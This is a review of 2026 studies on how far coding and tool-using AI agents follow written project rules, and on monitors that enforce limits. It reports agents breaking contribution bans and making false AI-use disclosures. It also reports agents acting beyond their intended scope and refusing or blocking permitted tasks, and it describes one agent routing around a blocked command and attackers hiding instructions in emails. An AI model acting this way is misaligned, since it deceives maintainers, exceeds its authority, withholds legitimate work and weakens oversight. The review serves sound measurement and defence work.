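Open-source projects often keep their rules in contribution guides. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents read these guides. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, has 106 bug reports from 49 repositories with written rules about AI contributions. Four agents each completed 280 runs. Software checked facts such as whether a test had run, and a language model judged the rest, citing evidence from the agent's record.

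When nobody mentioned the rules, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. (This excludes cases where the agent's software loaded the file automatically.)

Telling agents to read a project's rules does not ensure that they read or follow them. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) extracted 823 rules from the documentation of 12 projects and wrote a program to check each one. Four models, each in two agent frameworks, worked through 500 tasks. The prompt gave the address of the project's rules and told the agent to read them before starting. Agents tried to fetch the rules in 28.9% of runs and obtained some of the text in 12.6%. They broke 43.1% of the rules that applied.

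The researchers then repeated the runs with the rules in a local file, for 8,000 runs in all. The agents nearly always opened the file, but compliance rose by only about nine percentage points, so failing to find the rules was only part of the problem. The best combination of model and framework reached 71.2% compliance.

The effect of supplying the rules varied greatly by type. These are the average compliance rates in OpenHands, one of the two frameworks, for six of the eight types:

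| Type of rule | Agent had to look up the rules | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests and test style | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull request and release details | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI, including disclosure | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Models mostly write in the accepted style without the file, so it added little on style. Commit conventions are arbitrary (Django requires an issue number in the commit message, and Flask prohibits one) but easy to follow once the agent knows them. The agent still followed rules about AI use the least, even when it was given them.

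About half the violations in successful runs occurred during the work, for example when an agent committed changes without first running the test suite. A reviewer who sees only the finished patch would miss these. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) likewise found violations in customer-service records that checking only the outcome did not reveal.

The percentages may be somewhat inaccurate. Two engineers reviewed 150 of the checking programs and accepted 87.2% of them, and 64% of all the checks only approximate the rule they test.

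### Rules that go against a model's habits

If a model would have written good commit messages anyway, its compliance with a rule about commit messages is not evidence that it follows rules. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate rule-following from what models do by default. The study gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, three times each, for 2,160 runs in total. Each task carried 25 to 35 rules, though only 10 to 27 of them could be scored. The study also labeled the rules that go against what models normally do, partly by running tasks with the rule left out.

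Overall compliance ranged from 72.1% for StepFun-3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Every model complied less often with the rules that went against its habits, on average 5.8 points below its overall rate. The overall rate includes those rules, which account for 52% of the verdicts, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is larger, at about 12 points (5.8/0.48).

A language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and another model substituted for it in a small sample agreed with it only 62.1% of the time. The absolute compliance rates are therefore uncertain. The gap is better supported because it also appeared for all 12 models in the verdicts from ordinary code alone.

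This matters for contracts because a team usually writes a rule to change what the agent would otherwise do. An average compliance score includes many rules the agent would have followed anyway, so it probably overstates compliance with the rules the team cares about.

### Long sessions and the placement of rules

Agents also lose track of rules as a session goes on. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 software projects. In each project, a policy file set general rules, and the user then sent an average of seven requests. A project had about 91 constraints, counting each rule once for every turn where it was checked. Scripts checked the constraints that software could decide, and a judging agent checked the rest. In a sample, both methods agreed with human reviewers about 92% of the time.

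Across all turns, the models met between 60.6% and 80.4% of the constraints, but they met every constraint in only 1.1% to 12.7% of turns. Each turn has about 13 constraints, which helps explain the low figures. If an agent keeps each constraint 80% of the time and failures are independent, it keeps all of them in 0.8¹³, or 5.5%, of turns. At that rate, it would keep all three stated rules in the payment contract only about half the time. This is a good reason to keep the list of stated rules short.

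Every model met a smaller share of constraints in later turns. GLM-5.2, the best model, fell from 85.8% in the first two turns to 76.1% in turns nine and ten, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.4% to 49.7%. Only the longer projects reached those last turns, so some of the decline may come from harder projects.

This decline was much smaller for rules in the policy file than for rules in user messages. The hardest rules to follow were those that replaced an earlier instruction, perhaps because the old version was still in the conversation. For a pipeline, this suggests putting lasting rules in a context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads as standing instructions. It also suggests that a team changing a rule should delete the old one and start a new session. The evidence for the placement effect is imperfect, however, because Wen and colleagues put different rules in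 the two places, and those in the policy file may have been easier to follow.

Huang and colleagues ran a small separate test that avoids this difficulty. They gave nine older models two conflicting rules in different places, then swapped the rules and repeated the test, for 916 runs in total. The models were equally likely to follow rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's message. When a rule in one of those places conflicted with one in a tool's description, the models more often than not ignored the tool's description. They were least likely to follow rules in the description of a skill (a reusable set of instructions). The test used only four pairs of rules, and three of the nine models departed from this order. Still, a tool description seems a poor place to put the only copy of an important rule.

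The type of rule mattered too. Models in MTAC-IFBench almost always used the right file encoding and put files in the right place. They did much worse at carrying out several steps in a required order, keeping names and programming style consistent across a project, and staying within exact numerical limits. An agent can follow a rule about where a file belongs at the moment it creates the file, but to follow a rule about order, such as "test, then deploy, then check the service", it has to remember what it has already done and what must come next, perhaps across several requests.

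### Rules that tell the agent to stop

RepoComplianceBench includes some rules that require an extra step and others that require the agent to give up the task or leave part of it to a person. The ranges below cover the four agents:

| Rule | Nobody mentions it | Quoted in AGENTS.md | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not contribute AI-written code | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
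| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Too few cases | 0–33% |

In the last column, after the agent broke a rule, it received one message that named the rule and asked it to correct its work. This was by far the most effective way to get agents to run checks. According to the paper's introduction, reminders and quotations also improved verification, but the paper's results show almost no effect from either.

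Some agents made false disclosures, such as signing their work with the name of another company's model or ticking a box to declare that they had used no AI. Software with access to the name of the running model can fill in this information more reliably.

Bans had little effect. GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs when AGENTS.md quoted the ban, and the other three agents never did. After a message explicitly asked the agents to withdraw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Leaving a step to a person was tested in only nine or ten runs per agent, so an agent that scored zero could still have a true rate of 30%.

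Yang and colleagues conclude that agents will extend their work when told to but will not undo it. Their results fit that conclusion, but the reason does not seem to be a general weakness with prohibitions. In Harness-IF, models broke 20.8% of rules that forbade or capped something and 23.8% of rules that required something. The ban on editing read-only files also worked well for two of the three models that Lim and Neo tested. That ban ruled out one way of doing the task, whereas a ban on AI contributions rules out the very task the user asked for. The agent then has to disobey either the user or the project's maintainers, and it nearly always does what the user asked.

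The test's design may exaggerate this somewhat, because it counts commits and a written pull request description as a contribution even though a person could still decide not to submit them. An agent might reasonably prepare a patch and leave that decision to its user. This excuse is much weaker once someone has directly asked the agent to withdraw.

In a deployment contract, the riskiest stated rules are therefore those that prevent the agent from finishing its task. For example, "Do not release during a settlement window" is such a rule if the agent's only task that night is to release.

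### Boundaries that nobody stated

People who give instructions also leave things out. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how agents handle these omissions in 69 routine operations, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They gave the resulting 2,208 prompts to five combinations of model and agent software, with all confirmation requests turned off. A program then checked whether the changes to the system in each run matched the one correct action.

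In 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than it should have. The higher range in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, covers only the runs in which the agent took some action.

The agents did worst when the target was unclear. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of their actions were correct and within bounds. When it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several candidates, 8.6% were. In the vaguest cases nobody could have known which target the user meant, so any action was a guess. The agents could have asked, but how often they did ranged from 1.7% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Outright refusals never exceeded 2.5%.

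Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They exceeded the intended scope most often in live operations. The rate was 16.0% of runs on release-pipeline tasks, 59.8% on deployment and traffic tasks, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks. Ji and colleagues attribute this to shared settings, where an edit meant for one service can affect others.

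The models in this study were small or are now old, and real operators would have more context than a one-line instruction. Even so, naming the exact target, as the payment contract does, is an easy precaution.

### Whether agents ask before acting

A contract can tell the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the agent must first notice the ambiguity. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios about files, messages, purchases and code. Each model saw the proposed action in each scenario five times and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse, which gave 7,800 answers. The models were then given 48 of the scenarios to carry out with simulated tools, and could ask the user questions at any point.

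Every model asked less often when doing a task than when judging someone else's proposal. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. Pochampally cannot say exactly why, because the two tests differ in several ways. In the tasks, for example, the model had to devise the action itself, and nothing in the prompt mentioned permission.

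The models did far better when a written rule determined whether to act or ask. Three of them chose correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case. These cases were short and had the relevant rule in the prompt, so they were easier than a long night of deployments. The results still suggest writing a contract's rules as conditions the agent can check, such as "ask if more than one fix is waiting for release", rather than ones that depend on its judgment, such as "ask if the request is ambiguous".

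Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on real cases of agents exceeding their authority. The agents tested did so in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and ordinary pressure to finish caused more of these violations than malicious instructions did. Agents that asked the user first exceeded their authority less often.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and hold back authorized actions. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave 30 model configurations 106 scenarios, each with a proposed action and evidence about whether it was authorized. Each configuration judged every scenario five times. The models wrongly held back 28.1% of the authorized actions and wrongly allowed only 1.0% of the unsafe ones. In one scenario, an agent proposes to send a single debt notice, and signed records confirm the legal basis, the recipient's eligibility and a fair process.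 The case resembles a well-known scandal over unlawful debt notices, and 24 of the 30 configurations blocked the notice.

Models are not always this cautious as judges. In Pochampally's scenarios, they chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most human annotators would have stopped. One likely reason is that Serdar and Mertayak supplied explicit evidence about authority, while Pochampally often left the models to infer authority. A team could therefore get too few questions from the agent that does the work and too many objections from a model that reviews its actions, so it would have to measure both.

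### How far the results apply to newer models

The experiment with the most recent models is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 100 projects based on paid jobs from the freelance site Upwork. The initial requests left out important requirements, and the agents had to question a simulated client before they started building. A language model then graded their answers to 512 questions about what the client wanted, and acceptance tests checked the finished software.

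GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions and delivered 67% of the projects successfully. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and delivered 63%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% and delivered 60%. These models can evidently ask useful questions, but the experiment does not show whether they would choose to, because every agent had a separate stage for questions and could not write the software until that stage ended.

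The tests of rule-following used older models, and none included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models available in December 2026. Harness-IF includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and RepoComplianceBench includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newest OpenAI models in the other experiments belong to the GPT-5.6 family.

Newer models may well keep more of the rules they can see. GLM-5.2 met 80.4% of the constraints in MTAC-IFBench, compared with 76.5% for GLM-5.1, and its compliance fell less in long sessions than that of most weaker models. But progress has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, had the lowest compliance of the four models that Dang and colleagues tested when it had to look up the rules, at 51.8% in one framework. Its compliance rose to 67.6% when the rules were in a local file, the largest gain of any model. GPT-5.5 was the most reliable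 of Yang and colleagues' agents at running required checks, but was the only one that never withdrew a prohibited contribution after a correction. A team that switches to a stronger model should therefore test separately whether the agent will stop when a rule prevents it from finishing.

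## Experiments with limits enforced outside the model

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a prompt only makes a forbidden action less likely. A separate program that enforces the limit can block the action, even when the agent tries to finish its task instead of stopping.

### From a proposed action to a decision

An agent acts through tool calls, structured messages that name a tool and its arguments. A call has no effect until some program runs the tool, so that program can check it first. ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built for rules about order, works like this:

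1. The agent proposes a call, and the monitor intercepts it.
2. The monitor works out what the session would look like after the call, including running totals such as the number of reruns, and checks this against every rule.
3. If the call breaks no rule, the tool runs. Otherwise the monitor blocks the call, redirects the agent to a safe alternative or sends the decision to a person, depending on which rule the call breaks. Blocking is the default.
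4. After a refusal, the monitor deletes the call from its record of the session and tells the agent which rule applied and what it could do instead.
5. After a permitted call, the monitor checks the result before the agent sees it. It can withhold a result, but it can't undo what the tool has already done.

Under the payment contract, such a monitor would let the canary rise to 5% of traffic after two clean windows, block a release to a second zone, and refer a request for 10% to an engineer.

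The team also has to decide what happens when the checking program crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let the call through so that a bug in a check doesn't stop good work. For payments, refusing the call is probably safer.

A check also has no effect unless a program acts on its result. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) tested a checker on 45 constructed cases without a live agent. The checker allowed all 10 safe requests and flagged all 35 faulty ones, marking 29 to block, 3 to review and 3 with only a warning. However, it only returns a decision, which the system running the tools has to enforce.

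### Token budgets and caps on rounds

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote a Python solution, and another ran it against test cases and approved it or asked for a revision. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with a contract and once without.

| | With a contract | Without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | 50,000 tokens, 3 rounds, 6 model calls | 6 rounds |
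| Messages about the remaining budget | Yes | No |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average rounds | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Average model calls | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

Token use fell by 90%, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.0007). But the two conditions differed in their prompts, caps on rounds and token budgets, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the drop.

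The 50,000-token limit cannot have stopped any of the contracted runs. Those 70 runs used a mean of 3,461 tokens, with a reported variance of 10.1 million, which gives a standard deviation of about 3,180 tokens. In any set of 70 numbers, none can lie more than about 8.3 standard deviations from the mean, so no contracted run can have used more than about 3,461 + 8.3 × 3,180, or 30,000 tokens.

The saving must have come from the other caps, the messages about the budget, or both. Halving the number of calls accounts for only part of it, because average tokens per call also fell, from about 3,800 to 770. Shorter runs carry less history into each call, which would explain some of this drop. The agents may also have written less because they could see in the messages how much budget they had left, which would be an effect of a stated rule.

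The contracted pair solved 37 of the 70 problems and the uncontracted pair solved 42. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but an experiment this small could easily miss a loss that a team would care about. Working back from the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about 2 percentage points to a loss of about 16.

Even so, the contract seems worthwhile where tokens are expensive. Token use per solved problem fell from about 57,700 to 6,500, which leaves enough tokens for several more attempts at each failure. The experiment doesn't show how often another attempt would succeed.

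Ye and Tan also ran 50 research tasks in which three agents worked in sequence on a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. In one of these runs, the runaway agent mentioned earlier overspent its budget by 16,000 tokens before the monitor could halt it. Ye and Tan still report no budget violations because they count the budgets the system handed out, not the tokens the agents spent.

Quality varied 26.7 times as much without contracts as with them, but most of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run reduces the factor to 1.4.

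### The same loop with prompted and enforced limits

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to separating enforcement from instruction. In its comparison, agents translated a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. One agent translated files and another reviewed them, in a loop of up to five cycles.

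This loop ran in two systems. CodeScribe, an open-source tool, checks every tool call before running it, permits only listed shell commands and caps the number of iterations. Each iteration is one call to the model and the tool use that follows. The loop had the same design in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but its limits were only in the prompt and its agents had an unrestricted shell.

No CodeScribe agent exceeded its cap of 30 iterations, because the program itself stops the loop there. In Claude Code, where a prompt set the limit, agents often exceeded it, and one reached 67 iterations. The size of these overruns is the informative result, since CodeScribe's compliance was guaranteed. The Claude Code agents also never received an error message that might have brought them back within the rules.

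The enforced loop was cheaper as well. With Claude Opus 5 as the model in both systems, the totals work out as follows:

| | Enforced limits | Prompted limits |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3 | 2 |
| Files translated | 41 | 28 |
| Cost per file | $1.02 | $1.51 |
| Minutes per file | 3.0 | 5.4 |

Five runs are too few to attribute this difference to enforcement, and the systems differed in other ways. CodeScribe controlled how much of each prompt it could reuse from a cache, and the prompted runs took place a month later. Claude Code also kept private notes from an earlier run, which helped one of its two runs skip some awkward files. That run cost $1.18 per file, while the one without the notes cost $1.88. (The paper's headline saving of about two-thirds comes from comparing the loop with a multi-agent workflow, which had to give the same background material to many agents.)

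Enforcing strict limits may have raised costs for a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 5 translated only three files in each of its two CodeScribe runs, at $1.94 and $2.09 per file, and spent much of its budget retrying failed commands. Its one run with limits set in the prompt also produced three files, at $1.12 each. That is weak evidence, but a team that tightens an agent's permissions should check how much of the agent's work goes into actions the new limits block.

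CodeScribe's log also shows an agent working around a block. When the system rejected a command that used the text-processing tool awk, the agent did the same job in Python, which was permitted. This was harmless, and the error message was meant to help the agent find another way. But a list of permitted commands doesn't necessarily limit what an agent can do, because a general programming language can do most of what the blocked commands do. If a pipeline blocks the deployment script but leaves Python and the deployment password accessible, the agent can still deploy, so removing the password is a much stronger limit.

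### Detecting violations without blocking them

Bhardwaj evaluated his behavioral contracts in 1,980 financial-advice sessions with seven models from six vendors. In the central comparison of 420 sessions, contracted agents received the rules in their prompts, and a monitor checked each turn. An agent that broke a soft constraint got one chance to correct its answer. The baseline agents were not given the rules and had no monitor during the session.

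Contracted agents satisfied an average of 97.3% of the hard constraints, ranging from 88% to 100% depending on the model. The baseline agents, which weren't told what the constraints were, averaged 96.1%, with a range of 84% to 100%. Together, the prompt, monitor and correction raised the average by about one percentage point, and only two of the seven models improved significantly.

These percentages are the share of individual checks passed, not the share of sessions without a violation. Mistral Large 3 scored 88.2% but broke an average of 4.2 hard constraints per six-turn session, and breaking one is enough to breach the contract. The monitor only logged these violations, so the evaluation can't show whether blocking works.

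The paper puts more weight on soft constraints. Its abstract reports that contracted agents detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that the baseline missed. The baseline had no detector and so could not catch any, which means that this result by itself shows only that the contracted agents' detector flags violations. Bhardwaj argues that the contract also reveals existing faults, as a new test suite does.

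His own data count against this. He replayed the baseline sessions through the same evaluator after they had ended. If those sessions had contained the hidden violations, the replay should have found roughly as many as in the contracted sessions, but it found between 0 and 0.3 per session. The contracted agents may have broken more soft rules, for example because a long list of rules changed how they answered, or the replay may not have applied the soft rules in the same way. In either case, the contract did not uncover existing violations.

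The evidence for automatic correction is no better. In a further 600 sessions with four of the models, Bhardwaj removed parts of the contract in turn. Without correction, his reliability score fell by about 0.21, but that score counts successful recovery, so switching correction off lowers it whatever the agents do. Each model averaged the same number of soft violations per session with and without correction, to two decimal places (6.07 for GPT-5.2). The paper describes these sessions as independent, but independent sessions would hardly ever agree so exactly, so they may be the same sessions scored twice.

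### What blocking adds

Better evidence comes from experiments in which the monitor could actually stop the agent. Xiao and colleagues used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. They ran 40 tasks per field with Gemini 2.5 Flash under four conditions:

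| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent blocks forbidden calls | 90% | 98% |

Stating the rules in the prompt made the agent much safer, but the agent also refused many tasks the rules allowed. It completed 87% of permitted tasks when there were one or two rules, but only 18% when there were ten or more. A second model acting as a judge was stricter still. ContrAgent blocked as many forbidden tasks as the judge did and hardly any permitted ones, because it checked exact conditions instead of making a judgment about each request.

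Enforcement also held up better than prompted rules when the researchers switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The share of forbidden tasks that were stopped fell from 94% to 45% with prompted rules but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent, although the weaker agent completed fewer of the permitted tasks (68%). Enforced limits are therefore easier to carry over when a provider retires a model.

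The test favored ContrAgent in one respect, because its contracts came from the benchmark's own procedures, which are already written as a precise tree of conditions. A team's real policies are rarely that precise. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

Reddy and colleagues isolated the effect of blocking more cleanly, because they ran the same code with and without the checks. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the observed failures with GPT-4o mini, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

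They then added four checks that each compared a proposed change with the database before allowing it. Success over 250 runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 runs per condition produced almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five trials (pass^5) rose more, from 8% to 26%. In a smaller, unrepeated test with the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, so a more capable model was still attempting forbidden changes.

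Blocking can therefore help an agent do its job as well as keep it within the rules, since a forbidden change often ruins the task. But nearly all of the gain came from one check, on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly according to a comparison with the reference solutions. A check on baggage allowances blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. A program applies a badly written rule as consistently as a good one, so a team should review a sample of the calls each check blocks.

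Some of the benefit may also come from the refusal messages, which tell the agent what it did wrong. Reddy and colleagues did not compare these messages with bare refusals, or test whether emphasizing the same rules in the prompt would have worked as well. They also tested the checks on the same tasks they had written them for. In one task, the agent repeatedly triggered a check without finding a permitted way forward, and all five attempts failed. A pipeline needs a cap on repeated refusals, after which the agent must hand the problem to a person.

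Extra checks add little where tools already reject forbidden requests. On a set of retail tasks with such tools, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the extra checks, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

Access controls can also reduce success on some harmless work. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), agents succeeded in 68 of 69 harmless sessions when their calls ran directly. They succeeded in 60 of 68 under an access-control list and in 59 of 67 under another runtime control. Both controls denied every write outside the permissions derived from the reference solution, but an agent may sometimes have a good reason to depart from that solution.

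### Permitted actions that are wrong in context

An enforcement program compares an action with a rule, so it can't block an action that no rule forbids. Xiao and colleagues met this problem when they replayed recorded runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. Blocking suspicious tool calls reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. It might, for example, have put the attacker's message in its reply. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call using only values that were legitimate for the task, so the monitor didn't flag it.

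A tool can also change while its description stays the same. In Gupta's example, a tool declared read-only keeps its name and input format, but the service behind it starts writing records, and his checker would let the call through.

Coding agents can also make unnecessary changes. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) points out that an edit can comply with every policy and required order of steps before the agent has established that the change is needed. The paper's system, ECLoop, checks whether the agent has made the observations that would justify the repair. A similar rule might require a deployment agent to reproduce a fault before submitting a fix. This lets software check part of the missing context, but someone still has to decide which observations are enough.

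In the translation experiment, agents made a mistake that the limits didn't prevent. One Fortran file defined four levels of numerical precision, which more than 200 other files used, and the specification didn't explain how to represent them in C++. In two of the three CodeScribe runs with Opus 5, the agent created real number types. In the third, and in all three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrote plain integers. The two versions are incompatible, but both passed every test because none of the code translated so far referred to the new definitions. The agents had stayed within their iteration caps and used only permitted commands. Only one agent, in a Claude Code workflow with prompted limits, noticed the gap in the specification. It left the file alone and flagged it for a person.

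## Evidence from real code repositories

Public repositories record what agents did on real work under real project rules, whereas in an experiment the researcher chooses the task, the rules and when the two conflict. But many rules in a deployment contract concern things that are never recorded in a repository.

### What teams write down

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. Of the repositories with such files, 80.9% mark at least one rule as mandatory and 77.8% prohibit something. But 74.0% of the instructions give no reason, so an agent has little guidance in cases the author did not foresee. Among files with rules about writing tests, 4.9% forbid weakening a test to make it pass. Language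 models classified the instructions, and a human reviewer agreed with their choice of topic only 43% to 50% of the time, so the figures for particular topics are rough.

Agent context files cover deployment and security less often than building and testing. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files and classified a sample of 332 by hand. Testing came up in 75.9% of the sample, building and running the software in 63.0%, deployment and operations in 18.4%, and security in 14.8%. The low figure for security does not necessarily indicate negligence, since a team may rely on permissions and see no need to repeat them in prose.

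Existing code may also violate a written rule. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which others or use certain libraries. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. One rule file bans a library from business code that already imported it 107 times, so an agent working there gets conflicting guidance from the rule and the code. Ghimire and Damian suggest that such a file should state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

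### From instructions to checking scripts

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested whether agents follow individual instructions in these files. They combined the files from *Agent READMEs* with AIDev, a dataset that attributes pull requests and commits to coding agents, and matched each commit to the version of the context file in force at the time. This gave them 621 versions and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 repositories. They cite *Agent READMEs* with slightly different figures (62.3% for build commands and 14.5% for security).

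A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. It classified 10,324 as stated directly, 8,726 of those as also asking for something an agent could do, and 6,552 as checkable from the files in a commit. In a manual check, the model was right about checkability only 85% of the time, and most of its errors were rules it wrongly classified as checkable.

For each of the 6,552 instructions, a second model wrote ten checking scripts and ten test cases. Each test case was a pair of invented commits, one that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. For example, if the instruction was to write method names in a certain style, the script would look for names in any other style. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two test cases and another script agreed with it on at least 60% of the cases it passed. They chose these fairly lenient criteria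 after a stricter version rejected nearly everything in a pilot.

Half of the accepted scripts then had nothing to check, because no commit touched the right type of file. That left 2,053 instructions, or 13.8% of the candidates. Some categories shrank much more than others:

| Instructions remaining | All | Build and run | Security | Deployment and operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and actionable | 8,726 | 767 | 118 | 14 |
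| Also checkable from a commit | 6,552 | 189 | 99 | 4 |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 | 130 | 48 | 3 |
| With at least one applicable commit | 2,053 | 62 | 18 | 2 |

Compliance averaged 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions, but very few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all. If this split is real, a team that checks a few rules learns little about the others.

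Compliance averaged 63.6% for instructions on how to write code and 49.2% for instructions on testing. It was lower still, at 34.0%, for workflow conventions such as those for commit messages and branches, but this category had only 50 instructions, and the gap was not statistically reliable when the researchers required more commits per instruction. The low figure is surprising because agents in the experiment by Dang and colleagues followed about 90% of commit conventions when they had the rules in a local file. Real context files may state these conventions less clearly, or the scripts may measure compliance inaccurately.

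Copilot's commits had the highest average compliance, at 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The comparison does not adjust for the different rules each agent faced, so it is a poor basis for choosing between them.

### How far to trust the 59.8%

Permissive scripts raise the average. Most scripts look for a violation and report compliance if they find none, and 62.3% of the accepted scripts would approve a commit with nothing relevant in it. Voria and colleagues therefore ran each script only on commits that touched the right type of file. This removes many empty approvals, but a rule about one Python file still counts as applicable when the agent edits a different one.

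Inaccurate scripts probably push the average down. One of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a context file asked for descriptive test names and gave "refund_paid_once" as an example, a script with this mistake would accept only that exact name and fail an agent that chose other descriptive names.

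The scripts also read whole files, with no list of the lines the agent changed. This can bias the result in either direction, because an old violation counts against any agent that edits the file, and old code that complies can hide a new violation.

The median instruction had only three applicable commits, and 540 instructions had just one. Small samples push the scores of individual instructions toward 0% or 100%, because a single commit can only produce one or the other, but they don't move the average in a particular direction. They also can't explain the whole split. If agents followed every instruction at random 60% of the time, only about 9% of instructions with five commits (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) would score 0% or 100%. Among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% actually scored 0% or 100%.

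Faulty scripts could explain much more of the split. A script that demands the wrong name or approves everything gives the same wrong verdict on every commit. If 28.7% of the scripts for the 2,053 instructions are wrong, as in the manual check, about 590 instructions are affected, compared with the 766 that agents apparently never followed. Some of the split is surely real, but the study cannot show how much. Faulty scripts also make it hard to accept the paper's description of its non-compliance rate as a minimum. Voria and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that overly strict scripts lower measured compliance and that they cannot calculate the net effect.

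Counting only new violations gives a very different result. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 commits to code covered by an import rule and confirmed that 14 added a violation. The rate was 0.29% for commits made with an agent's help and 0.16% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two studies are compatible, since most commits have no reason to add a forbidden import and comply without effort. But a compliance rate clearly depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity to break the rule.

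Neither study can show whether the written rule had any effect, because the agent might have done the same thing without it. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) comes closer by comparing up to five commits before a rule changed with up to five afterwards, for 160 changed rules. According to Ghimire and Damian, the code followed the rules more often after the change. But a developer who has just rewritten a rule is probably also watching for violations and may correct them by hand.

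### Rules that leave no trace

"Run the linter" (a program that looks for style errors and likely bugs) is a clear instruction, but a commit doesn't show whether an agent followed it, because the agent may simply have written tidy code. Largely for this reason, Voria and colleagues excluded three-quarters of the clear instructions about building and running software from their study. The exclusion matters because about half the violations that Dang and colleagues found in successful runs happened during the work. Yang and colleagues likewise observe that when agents break rules about AI contributions, the violations "leave barely any trace".

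Security rules were hard to check for a different reason. A rule such as "validate all user input" can take many forms in code, and a short script will recognize only some of them. Most security rules looked checkable, but only 48 of those 99 got an accepted script, one of the lowest rates of any sizeable category.

The 621 file versions contained only 14 clear and actionable instructions about deployment and operations, and just two of these reached the final stage. Perhaps the passages about deployment that *Agent READMEs* found in 18.4% of files mostly describe the pipeline without telling the agent what to do. Coding style, testing and documentation account for about four-fifths of the instructions that Voria and colleagues evaluated, so their 59.8% figure can't be used to predict whether an agent will respect a deployment window.

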